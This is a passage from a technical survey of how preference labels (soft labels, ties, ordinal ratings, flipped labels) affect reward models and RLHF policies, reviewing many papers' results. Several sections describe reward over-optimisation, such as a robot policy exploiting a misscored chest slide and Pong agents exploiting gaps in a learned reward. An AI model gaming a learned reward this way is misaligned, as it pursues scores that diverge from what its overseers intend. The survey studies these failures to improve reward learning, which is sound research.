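
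To measure the gain, the experimenters used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. They turned its score differences on about 80,000 pairs into probabilities and produced four sets of labels with the same averages. They then trained two small models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), five times each on every set.

The table shows the variance of each kind of label for the pair with a probability of 0.73. It also shows the models' accuracy on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher, using pairs from outside the training data.

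| Possible labels | Variance for the example pair | Llama accuracy | Gemma accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 0.197 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.062 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.016 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 0 | 81.9% | 87.0% |

This is very close to the test of soft against sampled labels that is missing for control tasks, but it measures reward-model accuracy rather than policy quality. Exact probabilities raised accuracy by about five percentage points for each model. Adding only a tie gave two thirds of that gain for Llama and three quarters for Gemma. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all the models scored between 93% and 94%, so the choice of labels hardly mattered there.

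A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Without ties, Gemma's average loss against the true probabilities was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 50% for every pair. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the loss fell to 0.60. The ties evidently kept the score differences from growing far too large, as we would expect, since a tie label pulls the scores of two responses together. The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Gemma's RewardBench score rose from 83.2% without ties to 84.9% with a quarter of the pairs tied, but fell to 82.4% with three quarters tied. When every pair was a tie, both models learned nothing useful, since giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

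No people labelled these pairs, so neither experiment tests the assumption about raters. That assumption could easily fail, for the same reason as with the slider grades in the previous section. Nearly everyone would choose a summary over the same summary with a small spelling mistake, but most raters would call the correct one only "slightly better", which might count as 0.75 rather than a value near 1.

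As a remedy, the paper suggests telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response. Raters would then predict other people's choices instead of reporting their own impression. Nobody asked raters to do this in the experiments, so we don't know how well they would do it.

### Learning what "slightly better" means

Afsharrad and colleagues use *ordinal regression* instead of assigning a probability to each answer. This is a standard statistical technique for answers that have an order but no fixed distances between them. They assume that raters divide the range of possible score differences into intervals, one for each answer, and they learn the boundaries between the intervals along with the reward model.

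For example, suppose the boundaries are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones below zero. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is then "about the same", one between 0.5 and 1.5 is "slightly better", and so on. The rater perceives the true difference with some random error, which has a logistic distribution. If the true difference is 1, the model gives these probabilities:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
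| Worse, to any degree | 18% |
| About the same | 20% |
| Slightly better | 24% |
| Better | 26% |
| Significantly better | 12% |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's answer. For a single "slightly better" rating, the loss is lowest when the predicted difference is 1, halfway between the rating's boundaries, and it increases if the predicted difference is larger. The method could therefore handle the spelling mistake, at least partly, because "slightly better" doesn't have to mean a 75% chance of being chosen.

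The scale of the scores can still grow without limit. If every answer falls inside the right interval, scaling up all the scores and boundaries by the same factor lowers the loss, much as it does with deterministic labels. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this and add a penalty on large boundaries to stop the growth.

Tests of the method used two datasets of human ratings, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the mean accuracy over the six combinations of dataset and model for the best version of ordinal regression, which uses the same boundaries in both directions. RM-Bench is another test of how well reward models rank responses.

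| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft labels with fixed probabilities | 73.8% | 59.9% |

Ordinal regression has the highest averages, but it beat all three older methods in only seven of the twelve comparisons, and each result comes from a single run. In another experiment, one model's RewardBench accuracy was 84.3% with the original ratings, 80.8% when the researchers moved three quarters of the ratings one level up or down at random, and 84.6% when they moved all of them. More noise shouldn't raise accuracy, so differences of a few percentage points may well be chance.

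(The small effect of moving every rating is less surprising than it sounds. A shift of one level can turn a preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it never reverses a preference.)

The evidence is clearer that the method learns how strong preferences are. On 448 held-out pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact rating for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. For comparison, the researchers fitted boundaries to the scores of reward models trained with the older methods. The best of these predicted the exact rating for 16.1% and came within one level for 48.7%.

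### How large are the errors?

Afsharrad and colleagues also compared ordinal regression with a standard Bradley–Terry model that ignored the strength of the ratings. On RewardBench, the Bradley–Terry model misranked 433 pairs and the ordinal model misranked 282, or 35% fewer. In these pairs, the worse response outscored the better one by an average of 3.83 under the Bradley–Terry model and 0.50 under the ordinal model. The largest margins were about 20 and 2.5, respectively.

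They interpret the 87% fall in the average margin as better calibration, and argue that large errors could badly mislead a policy. But the two models' scores aren't on the same scale, because the penalty on boundaries keeps the new model's scores small and nothing similar limits the ordinary model's. Dividing all of the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would also reduce its average error to 0.50, without correcting any rankings.

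A fairer comparison would divide each error by the typical margin between responses under the same model. If the ordinary model's correct margins are also about eight times as large as the new model's, the new model's errors are no smaller relative to its margins. The share of wrongly ranked pairs doesn't depend on the scale, so the 35% reduction is better evidence, though it comes from one pair of models.

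Calibration normally refers to probabilities. When a calibrated model gives the first response a 73% chance of being preferred, that response is preferred in about 73% of such pairs. Error margins alone can't show whether a model is calibrated. The experimenters also didn't train a policy with either reward model, so the effect of the large errors on behaviour remains a prediction.

### Soft labels from a panel of reward models

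Most preference datasets record only which response people chose, so several methods from 2024 had to estimate the strength of preferences in other ways. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human choices, changing only the order of the data. They used the models' average predicted margin to estimate how strongly people preferred the chosen response.

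The dataset was Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which contains pairs of responses labelled by which is more helpful or harmless. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average margin was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response higher, even though they had trained on these labels. In one of these pairs, someone asked how to study for a test, and the label favoured the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice.

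The researchers had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs and sorted the pairs by average margin. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of those with the lowest. A reward model trained only on the lowest fifth of the training pairs did worse than chance. One trained on the same pairs with their labels reversed did about as well as a model trained on normal data.

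They then used both methods together, softening the labels of pairs with negative margins and requiring larger margins for strong preferences. The resulting policies were more stable in training than ordinary ones and did better in GPT-4 evaluations, especially on harmful prompts. The published results are mostly charts.

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, has more detailed results. It uses the logistic function of the average margin as a soft label. A pair with an average margin of 1 gets a label of 0.73, and a pair with a margin of −1 gets 0.27, which favours the response that the human rejected.

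They trained policies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and used GPT-4 to compare them with policies trained on the original labels, with 100 prompts per test.

| Test | Soft labels won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 69 | 24 | 7 |
| Requests for help | 24 | 60 | 16 |
| Summaries of familiar kinds of text | 64 | 8 | 28 |
| Summaries of other kinds of text | 61 | 5 | 34 |

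The same paper shows that reversing the most suspicious labels, without any soft labels, worked nearly as well. The policy trained this way won 66 comparisons and lost 10 on harmful prompts. On MT-bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10, ordinary training scored 5.82, reversed labels 6.22 and soft labels 6.32. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult questions, reversed labels scored 55.2% and soft labels 55.3% against the ordinary policy. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from correcting labels, and little from recording how strong the preferences are. The soft-label policy's answers on Arena-Hard were about 14% longer than the ordinary policy's, which could have raised its score if GPT-4 tends to score longer answers higher.

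Like RIME's filter, this method is unlikely to detect an error that most raters share, because all ten models learn from the same choices.

### Soft labels as targets or as weights

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) takes its soft labels from an AI judge, Google's PaLM 2-L. The judge is given a prompt and two responses and has to name the better one. The label comes from the probabilities it assigns to the two possible answers. The paper averages the label over both orders of the responses, because AI judges often favour a particular position.

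The paper compares three versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO rounds each soft label p, a probability, to 0 or 1. Conservative DPO uses p in the usual cross-entropy loss. Geometric DPO multiplies the predicted difference by 2p − 1 and then applies the loss for a label of 1.

For a soft label of 0.73, the three methods push on the predicted difference as follows. A positive number means that training increases it.

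| Predicted difference | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| 1 | +0.27 | 0 | +0.18 |
| 3 | +0.05 | −0.22 | +0.09 |

Conservative DPO treats a soft label of 0.73 as a target, so it stops widening the reward difference between the two responses when it reaches 1. Geometric DPO uses the label as a weight, so uncertain pairs have less effect on training and ties have none. But it keeps raising the preferred response's reward relative to the other's, so the labels no longer determine a finite difference in reward.

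The table below shows how often the resulting policies beat PaLM 2-L's own responses. Plasma Plan contains plans for everyday activities, such as going to the cinema. "Skewed" and "Stairs" are versions of it with more uncertain labels.

| Dataset | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful responses | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
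| Harmless responses | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |
| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 82.8% | 73.2% | 84.3% |

On five of the six datasets, training on soft labels worked worse than rounding them to 0 or 1. But conservative DPO predicted preferences best of the three methods when results were averaged over several kinds of response. Ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on familiar pairs to 62–66% on responses from other models.

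The paper attributes this to a mismatch between predicting preferences and generating text. In the tests, each policy always picked the most likely next word. Suppose the original model is ten times as likely to produce a poor response as a good one, the good response's reward is higher by 1, and the penalty weight is 1. Training then multiplies the good response's relative probability by e, or about 2.7, so the poor response is still nearly four times as likely. If yes-or-no labels exaggerate the reward difference to 3, the multiplier is about 20 and the good response becomes twice as likely as the poor one, which improves the policy's behaviour.

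But lowering the penalty weight to a third would have the same effect without exaggerating anything. Conservative DPO may have done badly because its accurate reward differences were too small for the penalty, not because soft labels are harmful. Settling this would require comparing the methods, each at its best penalty weight. In the experiments, geometric DPO worked best with a weight of 0.3 and ordinary DPO with 0.1.

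PaLM 2-L both labelled the training data and judged the outputs used to compute the win rates, so the win rates measure how well each policy matches PaLM 2-L's preferences, not human preferences.

A different experiment, in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024), found an advantage for soft labels as targets. The paper calculates each label as the logistic function of γm, where m is the difference between the two responses' ratings and γ sets how fast the label approaches 1. With a γ of about 0.33, a difference of 9 points gives a label of 0.95 and a difference of 3 points gives 0.73.

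The experiments used two datasets. One was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had rated the responses from 1 to 10. The other was a sample of 55,000 responses from Reddit, with quality measured as positive votes minus negative votes. The table gives MT-bench scores for two sizes of Google's Gemma model.

| Model and data | Yes-or-no labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, GPT-4 ratings | 6.09 | 6.10 |
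| 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 ratings | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| 2 billion parameters, Reddit votes | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| 7 billion parameters, Reddit votes | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gain from soft labels was small with GPT-4's ratings and up to 11% with Reddit votes. The larger model scored 6.84 before any preference training. Training on yes-or-no labels from Reddit lowered that score, and training on soft labels raised it. On RewardBench, soft labels from GPT-4's ratings raised accuracy from 59.4% to 62.3% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 75.6% for the larger one.

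This is the same cross-entropy loss that conservative DPO uses, so the two papers reach different conclusions about whether it helps. One difference is that Kim and colleagues chose γ by its accuracy on validation data. This let them adjust how large the reward differences become, whereas the AI judge's probabilities were fixed. Because γ was chosen this way, their labels also aren't measured probabilities. A reply's vote count depends on how many people saw it as well as on how good it was, and no single γ can correct for that.

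### Step grading, where hard labels won

Soft labels have also done worse than labels of 0 and 1 in mathematics. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution instead of comparing whole responses. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labeled each step by having a language model complete the solution eight times from that step. The soft label was the share of completions that reached the right answer, and the hard label was 1 if any did and 0 otherwise.

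In a first trial, the reward model trained on hard labels did slightly better than the one trained on soft labels at picking the best of eight solutions, with an average accuracy of 65.5% against 64.4%. Both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. The loss function also differed, with cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.

The researchers then made a larger dataset of 3 million examples. They kept the 1.5 million for which another language model placed the error where the completions had indicated. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before this filtering, but hard labels were substantially better on both tests after it.

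These soft labels estimate the chance that a particular model will finish the problem successfully, not anyone's preference or the chance that the step is correct. A correct first step in a very hard problem might lead to the right answer once in eight attempts, so its soft label is 0.125 and its hard label is 1. A wrong step can also get a high soft label if the model tends to correct the mistake. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish judging a step from predicting future success.

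This also suggests why filtering helped hard labels more. Once a second model has confirmed where the error is, a label of 1 nearly always marks a correct step, while the soft label for the same step still varies with how difficult the rest of the problem is. The result is a good reason to check what a soft label measures, but it isn't evidence against using preference probabilities.

### When the raters want different things

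A soft label based on the share of votes can be accurate without showing whether raters have different preferences or each choose at random. Suppose that six of ten raters always prefer short answers and four always prefer detailed ones. The soft label for a short answer against a detailed one is 0.6, but it would also be 0.6 if all ten raters chose at random, picking the short answer 60% of the time.

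The best policy differs between the two cases. If everyone chooses at random, short answers suit people about equally well. If there are two groups, always giving short answers disappoints four people in ten every time, and the developer could do better by offering both styles. The soft label records the size of the minority, which a majority vote would discard, but not who belongs to it.

Padmakumar, Jin, Kirk and He, in *Beyond the Binary* (2024), use estimated disagreement to limit how confident a reward model becomes. They focus on prompts with many acceptable answers and on responses that differ mainly in wording. Most datasets have only one choice per pair, so they generate synthetic judgements to estimate how much people would disagree, and add a margin based on those judgements to the loss. The resulting predictions matched people's overall preferences better. But the model still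 gives each response a single score, so it can learn that people disagree about short answers without learning that one group prefers them and another doesn't.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira instead propose training several reward functions, each of which can lead to its own policy. The set must satisfy *pairwise calibration*, which means that for every pair of responses, the share of reward functions that score the first higher matches the share of people who prefer it. In the example, six reward functions out of ten would score short answers higher, and four would score detailed ones higher. Halpern et al. prove that a small set of reward functions can represent varied preferences accurately, and their training method improved calibration in experiments.

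The method needs only the share of votes for each pair, so it works with datasets that don't record who cast each vote, but this limits what the reward functions can reveal. Suppose 60% of people prefer short answers and 50% prefer a formal tone, and each pair differs in only one of these respects. Everyone who prefers a formal tone might also prefer short answers, or the two preferences might be unrelated. Both possibilities produce the same shares for every pair, so a perfectly calibrated set of reward functions could still combine preferences in ways that few real people do. Recording which rater cast each vote would help to distinguish the two possibilities.

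## What a policy learns from a reward model trained on noisy labels

A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, which researchers often use to judge it, isn't enough to predict how the policy will behave. Training pushes the policy toward high predicted rewards, so the policy can end up relying on the few scores that are badly wrong. Randomly flipped labels mostly shrink the differences between scores, which does the policy little harm up to a point. However, a scoring error on a behaviour that is rare in the data but easy to produce can ruin the policy while barely affecting held-out accuracy.

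### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Suppose a robot is learning to walk. Under its starting policy, it walks normally in 98% of clips, with true returns spread evenly between 0 and 10. In the other 2%, it throws itself forward and slides on its chest, for a true return of 0.

Reward model A makes mistakes only on near-ties. It sorts the walking clips correctly into bands 0.4 wide, but reverses the order within each band. Reward model B ranks all the walking clips correctly but gives the slide a score of 12. Both models have an accuracy of about 96% on random pairs.

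*Best-of-n* selection takes n clips from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for high scores. The table shows the average true return of the chosen clip.

| Clips to choose from | Chosen by model A | Chosen by model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 8.7 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 9.5 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 9.7 | 1.3 |

Model A's mistakes never reduce the true return by more than 0.4. With model B, the true return peaks at seven clips and then falls, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a slide. The predicted reward of the chosen clip keeps rising even as the true return falls, a pattern called *over-optimisation*.

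Making the slide rarer improves the accuracy, but the problem still appears once enough clips are sampled. If one clip in a thousand were a slide, model B would rank 99.8% of pairs correctly, yet the clip it scored highest out of 1,000 would have an average true return of only 3.7. Reinforcement learning can do worse than best-of-n here, because a policy that produces the slide once by chance can learn to do it every time.

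### The right order with a weaker signal

When labels are flipped at a constant rate below one half, the fitted rewards keep their order, but the differences between them shrink. This matters when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, as it usually does for language models.

Suppose a language model gives a poor response 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the good one's true reward is higher by 4. With a penalty weight of 1, training on the true reward raises the good response's share to 86%. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the fitted difference is 2.05 and the share rises only to 46%. If 30% are flipped, the difference is 0.81 and the share rises only to 20%, even though both fitted reward models still rank the pair correctly.

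Halving the penalty would roughly correct for 10% label noise on this pair. But a true difference of 1 shrinks only to 0.78, so halving the penalty would give it the same effect as a difference of more than 1.5 at the full penalty. No single penalty weight corrects every difference. Best-of-n selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

### Flipping the labels in language datasets

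Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped random labels in four public preference datasets and trained reward models from four language models. They report that accuracy was unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels were flipped. The table shows how much of its peak accuracy each reward model kept when 30% of the labels were flipped.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
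|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

"Unaffected" is too strong for some of these results. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so a model that keeps 79% of its accuracy may have lost most of what it learned. If Llama 2 ranked 70% of HH-RLHF pairs correctly before the flips, it would have ranked about 55% correctly afterwards. Size alone doesn't explain the drop, since the chat version of the same model kept 92.7% of its accuracy.

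The flips also came on top of whatever errors the datasets already contained. If a quarter of the original labels were wrong at random, flipping 30% of them would leave 40% wrong. Predictions from HH-RLHF and LMSYS moved towards 50% faster than those from the other two datasets, and Shen and colleagues suggest that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with.

As the flip rate rose, confidence fell well before accuracy did, and the predicted probabilities gathered around 0.5 for every model and dataset. This is expected mathematically, because when 30% of labels are flipped, no probability above 0.7 is justified. Accuracy doesn't measure this change, since a pair counts as correct whether the model gives the better response a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

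Flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback lowered the reward model's calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. It probably fell because the original model was overconfident and the flips made it less so. Shen and colleagues point out that a model can have no calibration error and still be useless, for example by giving every pair a probability of 0.5. They didn't train any policies, so their results don't show how the reward model's lower confidence would affect a policy's behaviour.

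### Twelve thousand runs of best-of-500

In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) varied the language model, the dataset, the number of labels and the amount of label noise over more than 12,000 runs. In each run, a reward model selected the response it scored highest out of 500. A separate "gold" reward model, which had also supplied the labels, then scored that response.

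The six noise levels ranged from 5% to 38% wrong labels. All of the noise came from randomness in the choices, so the errors fell mostly on pairs of similar quality. A 38% error rate is therefore milder here than in Shen and colleagues' flip experiments.

The study compares the Bradley–Terry model with a simpler classifier, which predicts whether a response won its comparison without using the response it was compared with. SARA treats fragments in much the same way. Bradley–Terry models chose better responses when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the classifiers' choices worsened less and became better than those of the Bradley–Terry models.

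This result is surprising because the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. But these reward models were trained on 40,000 labels, mostly with one comparison per response, and a cruder method can do better when each label carries little information. The results are published as charts, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since any transformation that preserves the order leads to the same choice. This holds for best-of-500 selection, but not for a policy trained with a penalty, as in the example with the good and poor responses, or for an agent that has to weigh a gamble. Their runs used best-of-n, partly because training 12,000 policies by reinforcement learning would have taken too much computation, so they can't show any harm from compressed rewards.

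They also made noisy labels more informative by comparing responses to different prompts. Two responses to the same prompt are often about equally good, so choice randomness makes the label close to a coin flip. Comparing across prompts led to better choices, with the largest gains when the responses to each prompt were most alike. But the labels came from a reward model that scores every response on one scale, and people may find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a good poem.

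### How over-optimisation depends on the labels

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

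The over-optimisation in these experiments occurred without any wrong labels, because the labels were deterministic. A footnote says the researchers also tried sampling the labels but "observed noisier results"; it gives no numbers. Deterministic labels ignore how confident the gold model is, so the researchers rescaled the learned rewards afterwards to fit a validation set of soft labels.

Write d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The gain in gold reward followed these formulas:

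$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The values of α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model and its data. In both formulas, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d is 5. The best-of-n formula was fitted to data with n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

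More labels led to higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Weak evidence also suggested that reward models with the same validation loss withstood optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. So held-out performance can be a useful guide for comparing models that learned from the same kind of labels and are likely to make the same kind of mistakes. Models A and B in the walking example don't meet that condition.

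Gao, Schulman and Hilton distinguish two reasons why the true reward falls short of the predicted one. Suppose each score is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The expected true reward of a response with score x is then

$$x \cdot \frac{\text{variance of true reward}}{\text{variance of true reward} + \text{variance of error}}$$

If the two variances are equal, a response with a score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2. The score is too high, but a higher score still means a higher expected true reward, so errors like these can't make the curve turn down. The researchers attribute most of the downturn to responses unlike the training data, where the score no longer tracks quality. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the policy may write answers far longer than any in that data.

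In this account, random label noise mainly flattens the curve. It could also contribute to the downturn if a large network memorises individual flipped labels and makes erratic predictions for unusual responses. An experiment with flipped labels is needed to see how much this matters.

### A quarter of the labels wrong

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, ran a similar experiment with 25% of the labels reversed. They chose 25% because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Humans probably disagree more often on close pairs, though, so reversing a quarter of all labels may be a harsher test.

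Each policy used either one reward model or five. The five models were trained on the same labels but started from different random points. Their combined score was the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In the main best-of-n results, this penalty was half the variance of the five scores.

Suppose five reward models each give an ordinary response a score of 3, and give a strange response scores of 12, 2, 1, 3 and 2. Averaging the scores favours the strange response, which has a mean of 4. Two more cautious methods favour the ordinary response, which scores 3 under both. Taking the lowest score gives the strange response 1, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it −4.2.

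In best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, the cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, with or without wrong labels. Using the mean led to over-optimisation when 25% of the labels were wrong. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The percentage gain with noisy labels may be larger partly because the starting point was lower.

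With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation on their own and prevented it completely when combined with a small penalty (weight 0.01) for moving away from the starting policy. A single reward model trained on the noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, and this larger penalty made the final policy noticeably worse.

Coste and colleagues trained all five reward models on the same labels, so their method detects errors that arise by chance during training and erratic scores on unfamiliar text. Like the panel of ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF, it is unlikely to detect an error that most labellers share.

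In a 2026 experiment, Aouad and colleagues revisited the question with newer models and sampled labels, 33.6% of which differed from the noiseless ones. For each reward model, they tried many values of n and reported the highest gold reward. This is a more favourable measure because it stops the search at the best point, which removes most of the loss from over-optimisation. A developer can't choose n this way without knowing the true reward.

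Their theory offers some guidance on when to stop. Under it, the permitted divergence from the starting policy should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would justify increasing the Kullback–Leibler divergence by about 6.2, roughly the same increase as making n 500 times larger in best-of-n selection.

Aouad and colleagues also imitated penalised reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring responses among 8,192 samples per prompt. The reward again grew with the number of comparisons almost as predicted. But they tried a range of weightings here too and kept the best, which would compensate for any uniform shrinkage of the rewards. They list training an actual policy as future work.

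### Noise rates and win rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how noise affects DPO, which has no separate reward model. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and giving helpful replies, with between 5% and 50% of the labels wrong. They measured the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which a larger gold reward model scored the trained policy's response higher than the starting policy's.

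The win rate fell faster as noise increased. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The win rate was still above 50% with 45% of the labels wrong, so training was still worthwhile. With completely random labels it fell below 50%, which means training made the model worse.

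The experiment included three kinds of noise: constant flips, choice randomness, and random errors added to the gold model's scores before comparing them. At the same overall rate, they did about equal harm. We would expect only a small difference here even if choice randomness is milder than flips, because no kind of noise did much damage at low rates, and the kinds become more alike at high rates. Getting 45% wrong labels on the summaries required a temperature of 8, at which even a difference of 4 in the gold reward gives the better summary only a 62% chance of winning. The win rate also records only which response is better, so it could miss differences in how much better.

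Gao, Alon and Metzler conclude that the rate of noise matters but its type doesn't. However, they tested only noise that leaves the better response more likely to win each comparison. They didn't test structured errors, such as a consistent preference for confident but false answers, which can favour the worse response in some comparisons.

Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't reduce the harm from noise, and sometimes increased it. This fits the effect of flipped labels on reward differences, which already weakens the push towards better responses. A stronger penalty weakens that push further. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, also made the results worse. Filtering out low-confidence labels helped with some types of noise.

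The penalty did help Coste and colleagues' reinforcement-learning policies, which had a different problem. They were finding responses with mistakenly high scores, and the penalty kept them closer to familiar text. In both experiments, the penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the movement improves it.

Leaving out the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that win rates under DPO and similar methods follow the same formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found for reinforcement learning. Correcting for response length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

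### Failures with accurate labels

In control tasks, policies can exploit a reward model even when every label is correct. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training in Pong, the policy played endless rallies, although the 5,500 synthetic labels contained no errors.

An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so the early clips presumably showed it losing many points and winning very few. A reward model could learn from these clips that missing the ball is bad without learning that scoring is good.

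This is a *coverage* failure, meaning the data lacked the comparisons needed to judge the behaviour. More accurate labels could not have prevented it, because the labels were already perfect.

Coverage can also fail when the data contain too little bad behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained policies alongside reward models in the usual way, then froze each reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If the reward model had captured the task, the new policy should have learned it too.

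One experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, varied how long the first policy practised between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the first policy better but the new policies worse. Each amount of practice had ten reward-learning runs, with five new policies per run.

Most of the compared fragments showed good running when the policy practiced for 8 million steps in total, but they covered the full range from bad to good when it practiced for 1 million. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained mostly on good running gives poor guidance to a new policy, which starts out running badly and has to improve. The first policy no longer needed that guidance, so its score did not reveal this weakness.

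The labels in this experiment were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, so some of them may have been wrong. If the good fragments also had more similar returns, long practice would have produced more wrong labels as well as narrower coverage. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, although the shift in the data makes coverage the more obvious explanation. More practice did not significantly increase the failures in a smaller, grid-based task.

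A second experiment shows more clearly how missing data can mislead a policy. An agent could move between two rooms joined by a doorway and earned reward for staying in the inner one. The first policy mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outer room, and the reward models sometimes gave high rewards to places in it by chance. Some of the policies trained on these reward models went to those places and earned almost no true reward, while others did better than the first policy.

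Averaging five reward models solved the problem in all 20 of McKinney and colleagues' runs, because accidental high rewards in one model rarely matched those in another. Coste and colleagues also averaged reward models, but still saw over-optimisation when a quarter of the labels were wrong. This may be because they searched through 12,500 responses to a prompt, which gave many more chances to find a large error in the average than McKinney and colleagues' two rooms did. McKinney and colleagues also trained their five models on different resampled copies of the data, which should make the models' errors less alike.

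### What fresh comparisons can fix

Fresh comparisons, meaning those made on the current policy's behaviour, help with random label noise and with poor coverage, but for different reasons. They may not help at all with structured errors.

| Cause of the wrong reward | More labels on the old fragments | Labels on the current policy's fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Help, because the errors average out | Help, and correct the overrated behaviour that the policy has chosen |
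| Poor coverage | Don't help | Help, because they include the missing behaviour |
| Structured error | Don't help if the same people label them | Help only if the labeller recognises the fault in its new form |

The sliding robot's starting policy produces one slide per thousand clips, so only about two of 1,000 random pairs will contain a slide, and there is a 14% chance that none will. If the reward model overrates the slide, the policy will slide more often, which produces the comparisons needed to correct the error. Once half its clips are slides, 20 new random pairs will include about ten comparisons between a slide and a walk. Even with 10% of labels flipped, there is only about one chance in 600 that half or more of those ten favour the slide.

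Something similar happens with random noise. Suppose flipped labels lead the reward model to overrate one style of walking. Training makes this style more common, so it appears in more of the new comparisons, and the new labels don't repeat the old flips. Relabelling old pairs would also reduce the noise, but many of those labels would go to behaviour the policy no longer produces.

A labeller who mistakes the slide for fast running will keep preferring it, no matter how many new clips they see. In Ibarz and colleagues' Pong experiment, the agent learned to value hitting the ball over scoring even though labellers kept supplying comparisons during training.

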